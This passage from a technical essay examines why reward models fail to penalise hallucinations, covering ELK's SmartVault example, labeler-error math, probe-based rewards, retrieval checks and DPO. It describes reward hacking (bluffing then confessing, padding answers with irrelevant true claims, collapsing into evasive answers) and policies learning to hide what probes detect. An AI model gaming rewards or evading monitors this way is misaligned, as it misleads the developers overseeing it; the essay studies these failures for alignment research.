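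A third idea is to reward the agent for explaining itself. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, discusses a version that Christiano raised, in which the agent chooses both an action and an explanation. Its reward is the overseer's evaluation plus a bonus for how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out that this fails when a good explanation would lower the evaluation.

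With the invented values from earlier, an unexplained bluff scores 0.6, but the score falls to −0.4 if the policy admits that it is guessing. An information bonus of 0.5 raises the score for bluffing and admitting it to only 0.1, so the policy does better by keeping quiet. A bonus of 1.2 raises that score to 0.8, which makes the admission worthwhile. But a plain hedge still earns only 0.3, because it leaves nothing further to admit, so the policy now does best by bluffing and then confessing. A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, another copy of the wiki entry, makes the general point that an agent rewarded for information will choose actions that give it a lot to disclose.

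The same comment points out that the examples differ in what an agent can easily prove. An agent can justify its Sudoku fragment by showing the whole solution, and it's easy to give it a reason to do so. But there is no short proof that a picture contains no hidden message. If the picture does contain one, there is a short proof of that, but an agent rewarded for clean pictures has no reason to offer it. Similarly, a policy can support a factual claim by pointing to a source, but it can't easily prove that it isn't leaving out a reason for doubt.

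*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes using large penalties to compensate for an overseer that misses most bad actions. This requires a method that detects forbidden actions with a nonzero probability, however small, and a penalty inversely proportional to that probability. Suppose an undetected fabrication gains the policy 1 point and checks catch 1% of fabrications. A penalty of more than 99 points then makes the expected gain from fabrication negative.

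Penalties this large do harm when the checker wrongly flags a sound answer. If it flags one sound answer in a thousand, sound answers lose about 0.1 points on average, and the policy may learn to say less. Training also becomes noisier, because the policy gets no penalty for 99 fabrications and a huge one for the hundredth. No penalty helps with a fabrication that the checker would never detect.

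### The diamond and the camera

These proposals all try to move information from the agent to the overseer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked whether developers could instead train a model to report what it already knows. They call this problem ELK. "Latent" means that the knowledge is in the model but doesn't show in its output.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, a model learns to imitate those judgments, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some of them might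 keep the diamond safe, while others might let a thief take it and put a fake in front of the camera.

To predict the video correctly in the second case, the predictor must in some sense have represented the theft. So Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output, called the reporter, to the same network and training it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the right answers only in cases simple enough to understand. The researchers hope the reporter will also answer honestly in cases people can't understand.

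Two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- **The direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out about the world and puts it into human terms. It reports what the model believes.
- **The human simulator** takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would conclude, and reports that.

| Case | What happened | Human's conclusion | Direct translator | Human simulator |
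|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Diamond safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Clumsy theft | Diamond stolen | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Theft with a faked video | Diamond stolen | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

The training data contains only cases like the first two, where people can tell what happened. Both reporters give the same answers in those cases and have the same loss, so the data doesn't favor either one. They differ in the third case, which is the one that matters. If people made any mistakes in labeling the data, the human simulator fits it better because it reproduces those mistakes.

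Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because the predictor already understands the situation. They don't predict that training will produce the human simulator, but they deliberately set a strict standard, rejecting a training method if they can describe any plausible case in which it would fail. They didn't find a method that passed.

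Better labels help only up to a point. For instance, a person could operate the vault, try to fool other people with a staged theft, and then supply the correct label. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would get this case wrong. One that simulated a very thorough viewer, who checked for every trick a person might think of, would get it right but still miss tricks that no person could understand. Using AI assistants to expand human understanding raises this limit but doesn't remove it, because a large network might acquire some knowledge more easily than any process could explain it to people.

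For hallucinated facts, the limit may be high enough. Someone with a search engine can find out who makes the Volvo B58 in a few minutes. A reward model that simulated a patient fact-checker would penalize most of the false claims that users care about, even if it weren't a direct translator. But the people who label comparisons usually don't check facts that carefully.

### Applying the argument to a reward model

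The reporter and a reward model copied from the policy are built in almost the same way. Each is a network that has already learned about the world, with a new output attached and trained on human judgments. But applying Christiano and colleagues' argument to reward models requires two further steps, and both make the outlook worse.

Unlike the reporter's labels, which are answers to a question about the world, a reward model's labels record which of two answers a person preferred. The scores that fit these labels best are the ones that best predict the labeler's choice, so truth matters only as far as it affected that choice.

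The other step concerns labeling mistakes, which Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside because they thought developers could probably make them rare and the problem was hard enough without them. But preference data contains many errors, since labelers often disagree and may not check facts.

The pairwise loss shows what happens when labelers are fooled. Take a type of comparison between a true answer and a false one, in which labelers choose the true answer with probability p. Let d be the score of the true answer minus the score of the false one. The average loss is

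−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

This is lowest when σ(d) = p, which gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

This result does not depend on what the reward model knows. The last column below shows how training on these scores would change the odds of the true answer against the false one, calculated with the earlier formula for the best policy and the drift penalty β set to 0.5.

| Labelers who choose the true answer | Best-fitting score gap | Change in the odds of the true answer |
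|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | × 361 |
| 70% | 0.85 | × 5.4 |
| 50% | 0 | no change |
| 30% | −0.85 | × 0.18 |

In the third row, labelers don't know which answer is right and choose at random. Even a reward model with the right answer in its weights would fit the data best by giving both answers the same score. In the fourth, the false answer reads better and fools most people, so the best-fitting reward model scores it higher. When asked who makes the B58, Gemma already favored "BMW" over "Volvo" by about 63 to 1. If that pair belonged in the last row, training would raise the ratio to about 340 to 1, even with a reward model whose weights contained the right answer.

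Human mistakes teach a reward model to depart from the truth, and so favor the simulator, only if they are predictable. If labelers erred at random on 20% of all comparisons, no reward model could predict which ones, and the best-fitting rule would be to prefer the true answer everywhere, with a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. But the mistakes that matter for hallucination are often predictable, because people are more likely to accept a false claim when it is obscure, detailed and confidently worded.

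Bai and colleagues' largest reward model may have failed to use knowledge it had when it preferred the false answer about US presidential electors. The correct number of electors appears all over the web, so a model of that size had probably learned it. But the researchers didn't test whether it had, and the answer's unfamiliar style may also have misled the model.

### Can the knowledge be read out?

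If a network can hold knowledge it doesn't use, that knowledge should be detectable inside it. The most direct evidence comes from Gekhman and colleagues, whose probes sometimes identified a correct answer that the model never wrote. Ordinary training had left this gap between what the models encoded and what they expressed, without any particular incentive to hide the facts.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created such a gap in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. The resulting models can produce the right answer but state a wrong one when "Bob" appears, and researchers have an answer key to check against. The tests covered 12 datasets.

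The researchers trained probes on prompts where the models answered truthfully, then applied them to the Bob prompts. The model's output separated true from false statements less well on Bob prompts than on truthful ones, and their main measure was how much of this gap a probe recovered. For example, if the output had an AUROC of 0.95 on truthful prompts and 0.25 on Bob prompts (invented numbers), a probe that scored 0.87 on the Bob prompts would have recovered 89% of the gap, as their best method did. That method recovered 75% when the test questions were also harder than any the probe had trained on.

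That second result is relevant to the SmartVault because the probe behaved as a direct translator would. It learned from easy questions with reliable labels and still tracked the truth on harder ones where the model's output was false. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would have failed on the Bob prompts.

Probes in the middle layers worked best. Christiano and colleagues had suggested something similar on theoretical grounds. They considered penalizing a reporter for depending on late stages of the predictor's computation, because a human simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last, while a direct translator can use what the predictor computes earlier. A standard reward model reads the final layer, where information about what to write next may already have replaced information about the truth.

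They also found a counterexample in which a preference for early information favors the wrong reporter. A robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only then steals the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, it is settled that a person will believe the diamond is safe, though the theft hasn't happened yet. The human's belief is therefore available earlier than the truth.

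Later work supports the finding that models encode more than they state, including for errors that nobody trained into them. Tan and colleagues trained probes that detected a model's consistently repeated errors better than asking the model did.

All three studies trained their probes on labels for what was true, and the main difference with a reward model is that it learns from labels for what people liked. In the experiment by Mallen and colleagues, a reward model would be more like a probe trained on Bob's answers, including his mistakes. Their fine-tuning also required the models to produce the correct answers whenever Bob was absent, which favored keeping those answers available. Training on comparisons has no such requirement for facts that labelers get wrong. The probe results therefore show that a model often has the knowledge, but not whether a reward model will use it.

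RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. Reward models that started from the same Tulu 3 checkpoint, and so with the same knowledge, differed by about 11 points on factuality questions depending on which set of comparisons they were trained on. Either the less effective set taught the reward model to use less of its knowledge, or training damaged that knowledge, which seems less likely because the training was so light. The two sets differed in size, content and label quality, so we can't tell which difference caused the gap.

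### Is truth the simpler rule?

The optimistic answer is that a reward model will learn to reward truth because that is the easiest rule that fits most of the data. Truth is a single property that the network may already represent, and the new scoring layer only has to pick it up. Labelers' mistakes are more complicated because they depend on the topic, the wording and how tired the person was. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, so a reward model might learn to reward truth and treat the mistakes as noise.

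Christiano and colleagues consider a similar argument that a penalty on complexity might favor honesty, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while a direct translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's representations and human concepts. Their counterexample is a predictor whose model of the world is very large and very unlike ours. Translating from, say, the positions of individual atoms to the number of people in a room could be more complicated than simulating a person, and the simulator's complexity doesn't grow with the predictor's.

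That counterexample seems weak for the facts here. Language models learned about buses and manufacturers from human text, in human concepts, and simple linear probes can often tell correct answers about them from incorrect ones, so translation is probably easy to learn. But the human simulator is easy for a language model to learn too. Pretraining teaches the model to predict what people would write, so a reward model copied from a pretrained checkpoint starts with a good model of what people find plausible and may already have most of a simulated labeler.

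A penalty on computation doesn't clearly help either. In the SmartVault, simulating a person could mean working through a long chain of inference about a video, while the direct translator could reuse what the predictor had already worked out. Christiano and colleagues think this gives the direct translator an advantage in some cases, provided the training data contains hard enough inference problems. But predicting whether a sentence about a bus will sound right to a labeler is an easy problem that takes very little computation.

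The amount of data matters as well. Suppose labelers are fooled, in a predictable way, on a fraction e of comparisons. A reward model that always prefers the true answer does best by setting its score gap to match its success rate, which leaves an average loss of

−e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

A reward model that predicts the labelers perfectly can bring its loss close to zero. Now suppose that this second rule is more complex, and that the training method's preference for simplicity is worth 1,000 points of total loss. (The number is arbitrary, and real training has no such explicit price, though short training with small updates has a roughly similar effect.)

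| Comparisons where labelers are fooled | Number of comparisons | Total loss from always preferring truth | Rule that training favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 500 | Truth |
| 20% | 10,000 | 5,000 | Predicting labelers |
| 2% | 10,000 | 980 | Truth, barely |
| 2% | 100,000 | 9,800 | Predicting labelers |

A reward model that ignores the labelers' mistakes accumulates more training loss as comparisons are added, while the extra complexity of a rule that predicts those mistakes stays fixed. On this simple model, collecting more comparisons of the same quality eventually makes a reward model less truthful on the questions that fool people. A smaller set of carefully checked comparisons could do better. In practice, a reward model would probably use truth in general, with a few simple corrections for the most predictable mistakes, such as a harmful bonus for confidence.

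Experiments with weak supervisors give mixed evidence. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models clearly outperformed their supervisors on language tasks with definite answers, which fits the idea that a strong model can pick out the intended rule despite errors in its labels. But they improved little on their supervisors at predicting preferences, the task closest to reward modeling. This may be partly because no single simple rule determines which answer people prefer. If so, the optimistic reply works better for a model trained to judge only truth than for one trained to judge overall quality.

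Developers might be able to test for honesty without knowing the answers by looking for inconsistencies across inputs, an approach that Christiano and colleagues consider. If a reporter describes tampering when it is obvious on camera but not in a nearly identical case where it is hidden, a person comparing the two might become suspicious. Developers could similarly check whether a reward model scores "Volvo makes the B58" and "the B58 is a BMW product" as if both could be true. This would catch scores that depend on wording, but not a reward model that consistently rewarded a popular myth. A reporter could also learn to look consistent without being honest.

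The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize for ELK proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator ignores everything that doesn't show on camera. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories a person would find believable. Its answers vary a great deal but are no more related to what happened than a human simulator's.

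Christiano and colleagues also say that if they had to deploy a powerful system with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different data and different penalties, then treat an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails is most likely simulating a human, and a simulated human wouldn't raise an alarm that real people had no grounds for, so one report of tampering should outweigh a majority that report none. Developers could try the same with several reward models built from one checkpoint, marking an answer down when any of them scores its factual claims unusually low. This would work only if at least one of the models had learned to use its knowledge, and it would stop working if developers trained them to disagree just to make them more varied.

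## Can the missing knowledge be supplied in other ways?

Developers can compensate for facts missing from a reward model's checkpoint by giving the grader outside information, such as a web page or a reference answer, or by building the reward from signs of what the policy itself knows. Only outside information can correct the policy when it believes something false.

### Showing the reward model the facts

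In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of outside information by training versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. Crowdworkers compared answers to 10,000 prompts and were told to choose the one with fewer hallucinations. The researchers started the reward model from the supervised fine-tuned model, much as Meta did for Llama 2. In early experiments, this reward model sometimes missed hallucinations. The researchers attribute this to a weakness inherited from the fine-tuned model, which connected images to text poorly.

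One remedy adds text to the reward model's input. For most photos, the text is five human-written captions from an existing dataset. For some questions, it is a written explanation of the right answer. The reward model gets this text both in training and when it scores responses, while the policy gets only the image and the question. If the policy describes a woman riding a motorcycle and the captions describe a parked one, the reward model can catch the error by comparing the two texts. The method also lowers the reward for longer responses and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

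These results are for a 7B policy, and higher scores are better on both tests.

| Training | Reward model size | General quality (LLaVA-Bench) | Avoiding hallucination (MMHal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with added facts and penalties | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 |

A larger reward model improved the answers overall but didn't reduce hallucination. Sun and colleagues found that under ordinary RLHF the policy raised its score by writing longer answers. The full method did reduce hallucination, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the captions and how much from the penalties. The hallucination test also has only 96 questions, and short or evasive answers can score well on it.

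### Checking answers against the web

Captions exist only for photos that somebody has described. For ordinary questions, developers can search for evidence instead. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, call their version binary retrieval-augmented reward. It works like this:

1. GPT-4.1 goes through real chatbot conversations and picks prompts whose answers contain checkable facts.
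2. The researchers search the web using an existing answer to each prompt and save up to ten pages. They drop the prompt if they find fewer than three.
3. During training, the policy writes several answers to the prompt. A keyword search picks the eight saved passages most relevant to each one.
4. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the answer with the passages. The answer scores 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.
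5. The training algorithm makes answers more likely if they beat the average score for the same prompt. This algorithm is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and it includes the usual penalty for drifting from the original policy.

The checking model only has to detect that a saved page contradicts the answer, so it doesn't need to have learned who makes the Volvo B58. But a false claim also scores 1 if the saved pages don't mention the subject, so an invented detail on a side topic has a fair chance of passing.

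Chen and colleagues compared this reward with others on Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of claims in long answers that were false, the share of short questions answered wrongly, and a measure of general quality.

| Reward | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| A language model's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
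| Share of claims that retrieved text supports | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Yes-or-no check for contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The quality rating is the closest of these to a standard reward model, since it involves no retrieved evidence. Training on it made long answers slightly less accurate. With the yes-or-no reward, the average biography fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). On PopQA, the policy declined to answer 55% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers made it guess, it did as well as before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

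Partial credit lets the policy raise its score without fixing its errors, which is a reason to use a yes-or-no score even though a finer one carries more information. Suppose an answer makes five true claims and five false ones. Its share of true claims is 50%, and adding ten safe, trivial claims raises that to 75%. Under the yes-or-no reward, both versions score 0 because they still contain false claims. The policy trained on the share of supported claims did move toward vague statements and irrelevant facts.

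A yes-or-no score doesn't protect general quality by itself, though. Quality still suffered when any answer with at least half its claims supported got a score of 1. Checking the whole answer at once and failing it for a single error also matter.

A very short answer rarely contradicts anything, so the policy can score well by saying little. Even "I don't know" scores 1, the same as a correct answer, and only the drift penalty keeps the policy answering. In the exact solution given earlier, answers with equal scores keep their original proportions. If a policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time, wrongly 70% and abstains 10%, and training removes the wrong answers, it will then be right 67% of the time and abstain 33%. The risk of saying too little is greater with long answers, because few detailed drafts are free of errors and those that are tend to be short. In one test the policy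 did collapse into brief, uninformative answers, and the researchers had to triple the penalty to stop it.

### How much should "I don't know" earn?

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. It trains the policy with GRPO, which compares each answer with the policy's other attempts at the same question. If the other attempts are all wrong, "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely. If most are right, it scores below average and becomes less likely. The policy can therefore learn to abstain on questions it tends to get wrong, without anyone labeling those questions in advance.

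The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with search results in the prompt, and varied the score for abstaining. The break-even column uses the earlier formula, (1 + h)/2, where h is the score for a hedge.

| Score for "I don't know" | Break-even chance of being right | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
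| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The policy moved in the direction the formula predicts. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 halved the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by less than four points, which is a good trade for most uses. Wei and colleagues prefer 0 because it gives the largest gap between correct and wrong answers. But that measure also counts an abstention as 0, so it favors a reward that scores abstentions the same way. A developer who thinks an abstention has some value to the user might reasonably choose a higher score.

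The researchers also tried giving a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions that the original model had missed in all 256 samples. This slightly lowered the average result across four sets of questions. They suspect that the list of missed questions goes out of date because the policy can recall more as training proceeds.

### Rewards that help the policy remember

That suspicion fits a finding in *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to answer factual questions without reasoning first. A judge model compared each answer with a reference and scored it 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The researchers removed any test question that asked for a fact in the training set.

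On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from 30.2% correct to 46.4%. Across three models and three datasets, the average relative gain was about 27%. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers left Llama at 29.5%.

Since the test facts weren't in the training data, the models must have stored most of them already. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from each original model to see how often the right one appeared. Among test questions that a model first got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those where the right answer appeared in 9 to 16 samples, and 6–13% of those where it never appeared. With 256 attempts per question, the original models could usually find the same facts, so training mainly turned a rare right answer into the usual one.

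The hardest training questions helped most. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. The policy attempts each question many times during training, and when an attempt is correct, the reward makes that answer more likely in later attempts.

This only works if the grader recognizes the rare correct answer. If Gemma wrote "Volvo Buses" once in several thousand attempts, a reward model that couldn't tell it from "BMW" would give both the same score, and training would not favor the correct one. A reward model that lacks the relevant knowledge can therefore leave the policy unable to state things it has stored, besides any falsehoods it encourages. Even a grader with the right answers can use them poorly. Llama reached only 32.1% when the researchers required an exact text match instead of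 using a judge.

With this method, no model improved much on SimpleQA, where the models almost never produced a correct answer, and Llama got slightly worse. The reward also gave no credit for abstaining, so it did not discourage guessing.

### Do these gains hold up?

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five published methods but could not fully reproduce any of them (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026).

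| Method | Basis of the reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Share of claims that evidence supports | Biographies became more factual, as published, but answers were less helpful than published |
| FactAlign | Supported claims, scored by answer and by sentence | The released model beat its base model, but a retrained one didn't |
| KnowRL | Reference answers and Wikipedia | Training was stable, as published, but the released model abstained on most SimpleQA questions, and its score left those out |
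| FactGRPO | Supported claims, plus a relevance rating | Accuracy rose slightly and the number of true claims fell |
| FAITH | Reference answers and an estimate of what the model knows | Gains appeared on two of four datasets and were smaller on average |

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with all five methods and gave the resulting models the same tests. Only two results were significantly better than the untrained model's. FAITH had high accuracy on biographies, but these had shrunk to about a sentence with 0.4 supported claims on average, so the accuracy meant little. FactGRPO showed a small gain on biographies, but only when the researchers excluded irrelevant claims.

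A policy could raise its FactGRPO reward by adding true but irrelevant claims. The reward's main term is S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number that evidence supports. An answer with five supported claims out of ten scores 5/11, or 0.45. Adding ten supported but irrelevant claims raises the score to 15/21, or 0.71. A separate term for relevance was supposed to prevent this but had too little weight. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims, and that 36% of the trained model's biographies contained some.

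But filler was just as common with the other methods that wrote full-length biographies, at 36–46%. So although the reward clearly gives higher scores for filler, the evidence that it made the policy write more of it is weaker. The yes-or-no reward doesn't have this problem, because extra true statements can't raise a score of 1 or make up for an error.

This is limited evidence against the other results. Amatya and colleagues didn't test the yes-or-no reward, TruthRL or the recall training. They trained each method only once, on one 8B model, and with less computing power than the original papers used. In the first reproduction, FactGRPO got about a tenth of its published training. A reward much like FactGRPO's cut false claims in long answers by about a third in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. The results for Chen and colleagues' own method look strong, but nobody in this study has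 rerun them.

Measurement is a problem too. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against Wikipedia instead of web search results, measured accuracy fell by about 20 points, a larger change than any method produced. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A reward with these errors would often penalize the policy for true statements, probably obscure ones most of all.

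### Rewarding claims the model is sure of

The model's own confidence might replace outside evidence when that evidence is patchy. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on biographies and medical questions. GPT-3.5 split each response into claims and turned each claim into a question. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" became "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" Llama 1 7B then answered the question 20 times. If 18 of those answers agreed, the claim scored 0.9. Each response's score was the average of its claims' scores, and the researchers trained the policy to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair.

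They compared this with a version that checked the claims against Wikipedia. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Training | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share true, biographies | Share true, medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70% | 64% |
| Confidence reward | 11.3 | 2.1 | 85% | 70% |
| Wikipedia reward | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% | 78% |

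In biographies, the confidence version removed about as many false claims as the Wikipedia version, but only the Wikipedia version added true ones. The test favored the Wikipedia version, because the tool that counted errors had also produced its training scores, though human checkers confirmed a large gain for it with Llama 1. On medical questions with Llama 1, the confidence version raised false claims from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer.

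Another flaw in the confidence score is that it measures how consistently the model answers the question, not whether those answers match the claim. If the claim is that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute and the model answers "cello" all 20 times, the false claim gets a perfect score. As Tian and colleagues describe it, the reward therefore steers the policy toward subjects it knows well but can't catch a false claim about such a subject, even when the model knows the right answer. Comparing the 20 answers with the claim would fix this, but it wouldn't help with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

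The Llama 2 results also don't quite show a policy learning from its own knowledge, because the confidence scores came from Llama 1. The older model may have lacked some of the newer one's knowledge, which would be a small knowledge mismatch.

### Reading the reward from activations

Probes can sometimes pick out a correct answer that a model doesn't give, so they might make a better reward than the model's stated or sampled answers. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) built such a reward at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They trained Gemma 3 12B on prompts that ask for long factual answers.

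The pipeline first uses two probes to find suspect claims. One marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the chance that the claim is false. When that chance is high, the system prompts the policy, in a separate conversation, to choose whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and to write a response.

Two more probes then score the response, one for retractions and one for corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic. After training, the system can write 32 responses to each suspect claim, keep the one with the highest probe score, and insert it into the answer before the policy continues.

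The headline result is 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure has three parts:

- **10 points came from the policy itself**, which made fewer false claims even without the probes.
- **35 points came from placing corrections in the text.** Once an answer contained a correction, the policy made fewer false claims in the rest of it.
- **13 points came from the corrections and retractions**, which resolved false claims the policy had already made.

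So most of the improvement depends on running the probes whenever the model is used. The reduction was 31% without corrections placed in the text. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction when the researchers gave it the probes and let it insert its own corrections. The 10 points are the relevant figure for how a reward shapes a policy. That improvement is modest, but it didn't come from shorter answers with fewer claims, as the average stayed at about 63 claims per answer.

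There is better evidence that the probes detect information the model can't easily report. The researchers had the original model write 256 responses to each suspect claim, then chose the best either by probe score or by the model's own ratings from 1 to 10. The responses chosen by probe score were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often.

The probes still depended on outside knowledge, because they learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had web search. A small probe can't store thousands of facts, so the labels mostly taught it which internal signals go with truth. The benefit of the probes is their lower cost. The researchers estimate that using Gemini for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800. Gemini also labeled the data for the final evaluation, so the evaluation could miss any mistake Gemini makes consistently.

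### Can the policy learn to fool the probes?

Many researchers worry that training against a probe will teach the policy to hide what the probe detects. If the reward came from the policy's own activations, training could change how the policy represents false claims until the probe no longer detected them. The policy would still make false claims, and developers would have lost a way to find them.

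Prasad and colleagues reduce this risk by running the reward probes on the frozen copy. The policy can change the text the copy reads but not how the copy processes it. The policy could still learn wording that leads the probes to score a false correction as true, which is ordinary reward hacking.

They found little sign that training had scrambled the signals the probes rely on. When they used the reward probes after training to choose the best of 32 responses, the success rate was nearly the same whether the probes read activations from the frozen copy or the trained policy. But the run lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers say that more training could change the result.

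### When the policy is its own reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model altogether. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. It starts from the exact solution given earlier and writes Z(x) for the constant that makes the probabilities total 1. Solving for the reward gives

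r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. DPO puts the remaining difference into the usual pairwise loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. The policy is then its own "implicit" reward model, and an answer's score depends on how much more likely training has made that answer.

When the policy and the reward model share one set of weights, the reward model can't lack a fact that the policy has stored. But the score doesn't automatically reflect that knowledge. Before training, π equals π_ref, so every answer gets the same score, whatever facts the weights store. Differences in score have to come from training on comparisons, so labelers' mistakes matter here too.

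A correct ranking also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose training halves Gemma's 63-to-1 preference for "BMW" over "Volvo". With β at 0.1, "Volvo" scores higher by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, so the implicit reward model ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still generates "BMW" about 31 times as often as "Volvo".

Implicit reward models also often generalize worse than standard ones, though both can start from the same model and use the same data and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* One suggested reason was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They proved that it can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them, then confirmed this with a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns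 to the start. The implicit reward model recognized valid routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the standard one, without ever writing a valid route.

Their own explanation is that implicit reward models depend too much on exact wording. Let h be the internal state that a model produces for a prompt and answer. If only the scoring layer of a standard reward model is changing, one training step on a comparison changes the score of some new answer in proportion to

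⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

The expression in angle brackets measures how closely the two states align. An answer that means the same as the chosen one usually has a similar internal state, so its score rises too, even if the two answers share no words. But in an implicit reward model, the score is a probability, so making "Yes" more likely as the first word of a reply can make "Sure" less likely, although the two mean the same.

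Razin and colleagues tested this with replies that agreed or disagreed with a statement. Standard and implicit reward models both learned to prefer agreement perfectly. On reworded replies, the standard models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. That is far worse than guessing, so training on the original wording had pushed the scores for the new wording in the wrong direction. In more realistic tests with six models, implicit reward models were usually worse than standard ones on paraphrased or translated answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code.

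None of these tests involved recalled facts. If the same thing happens with them, training a model to prefer "Volvo makes the B58" might barely raise the likelihood of "The B58 is a Volvo product", or even lower it. A standard reward model that had the fact would be more likely to reward both.

DPO also usually learns from a fixed set of answers, so it can't reinforce a rare correct answer that the model produces later. This may be why it improved recall only slightly in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where Llama reached 30.5% on Natural Questions with DPO and 46.4% with reinforcement learning. Amatya and colleagues found no clear advantage for either approach, but the methods they compared had barely improved on the untrained model.
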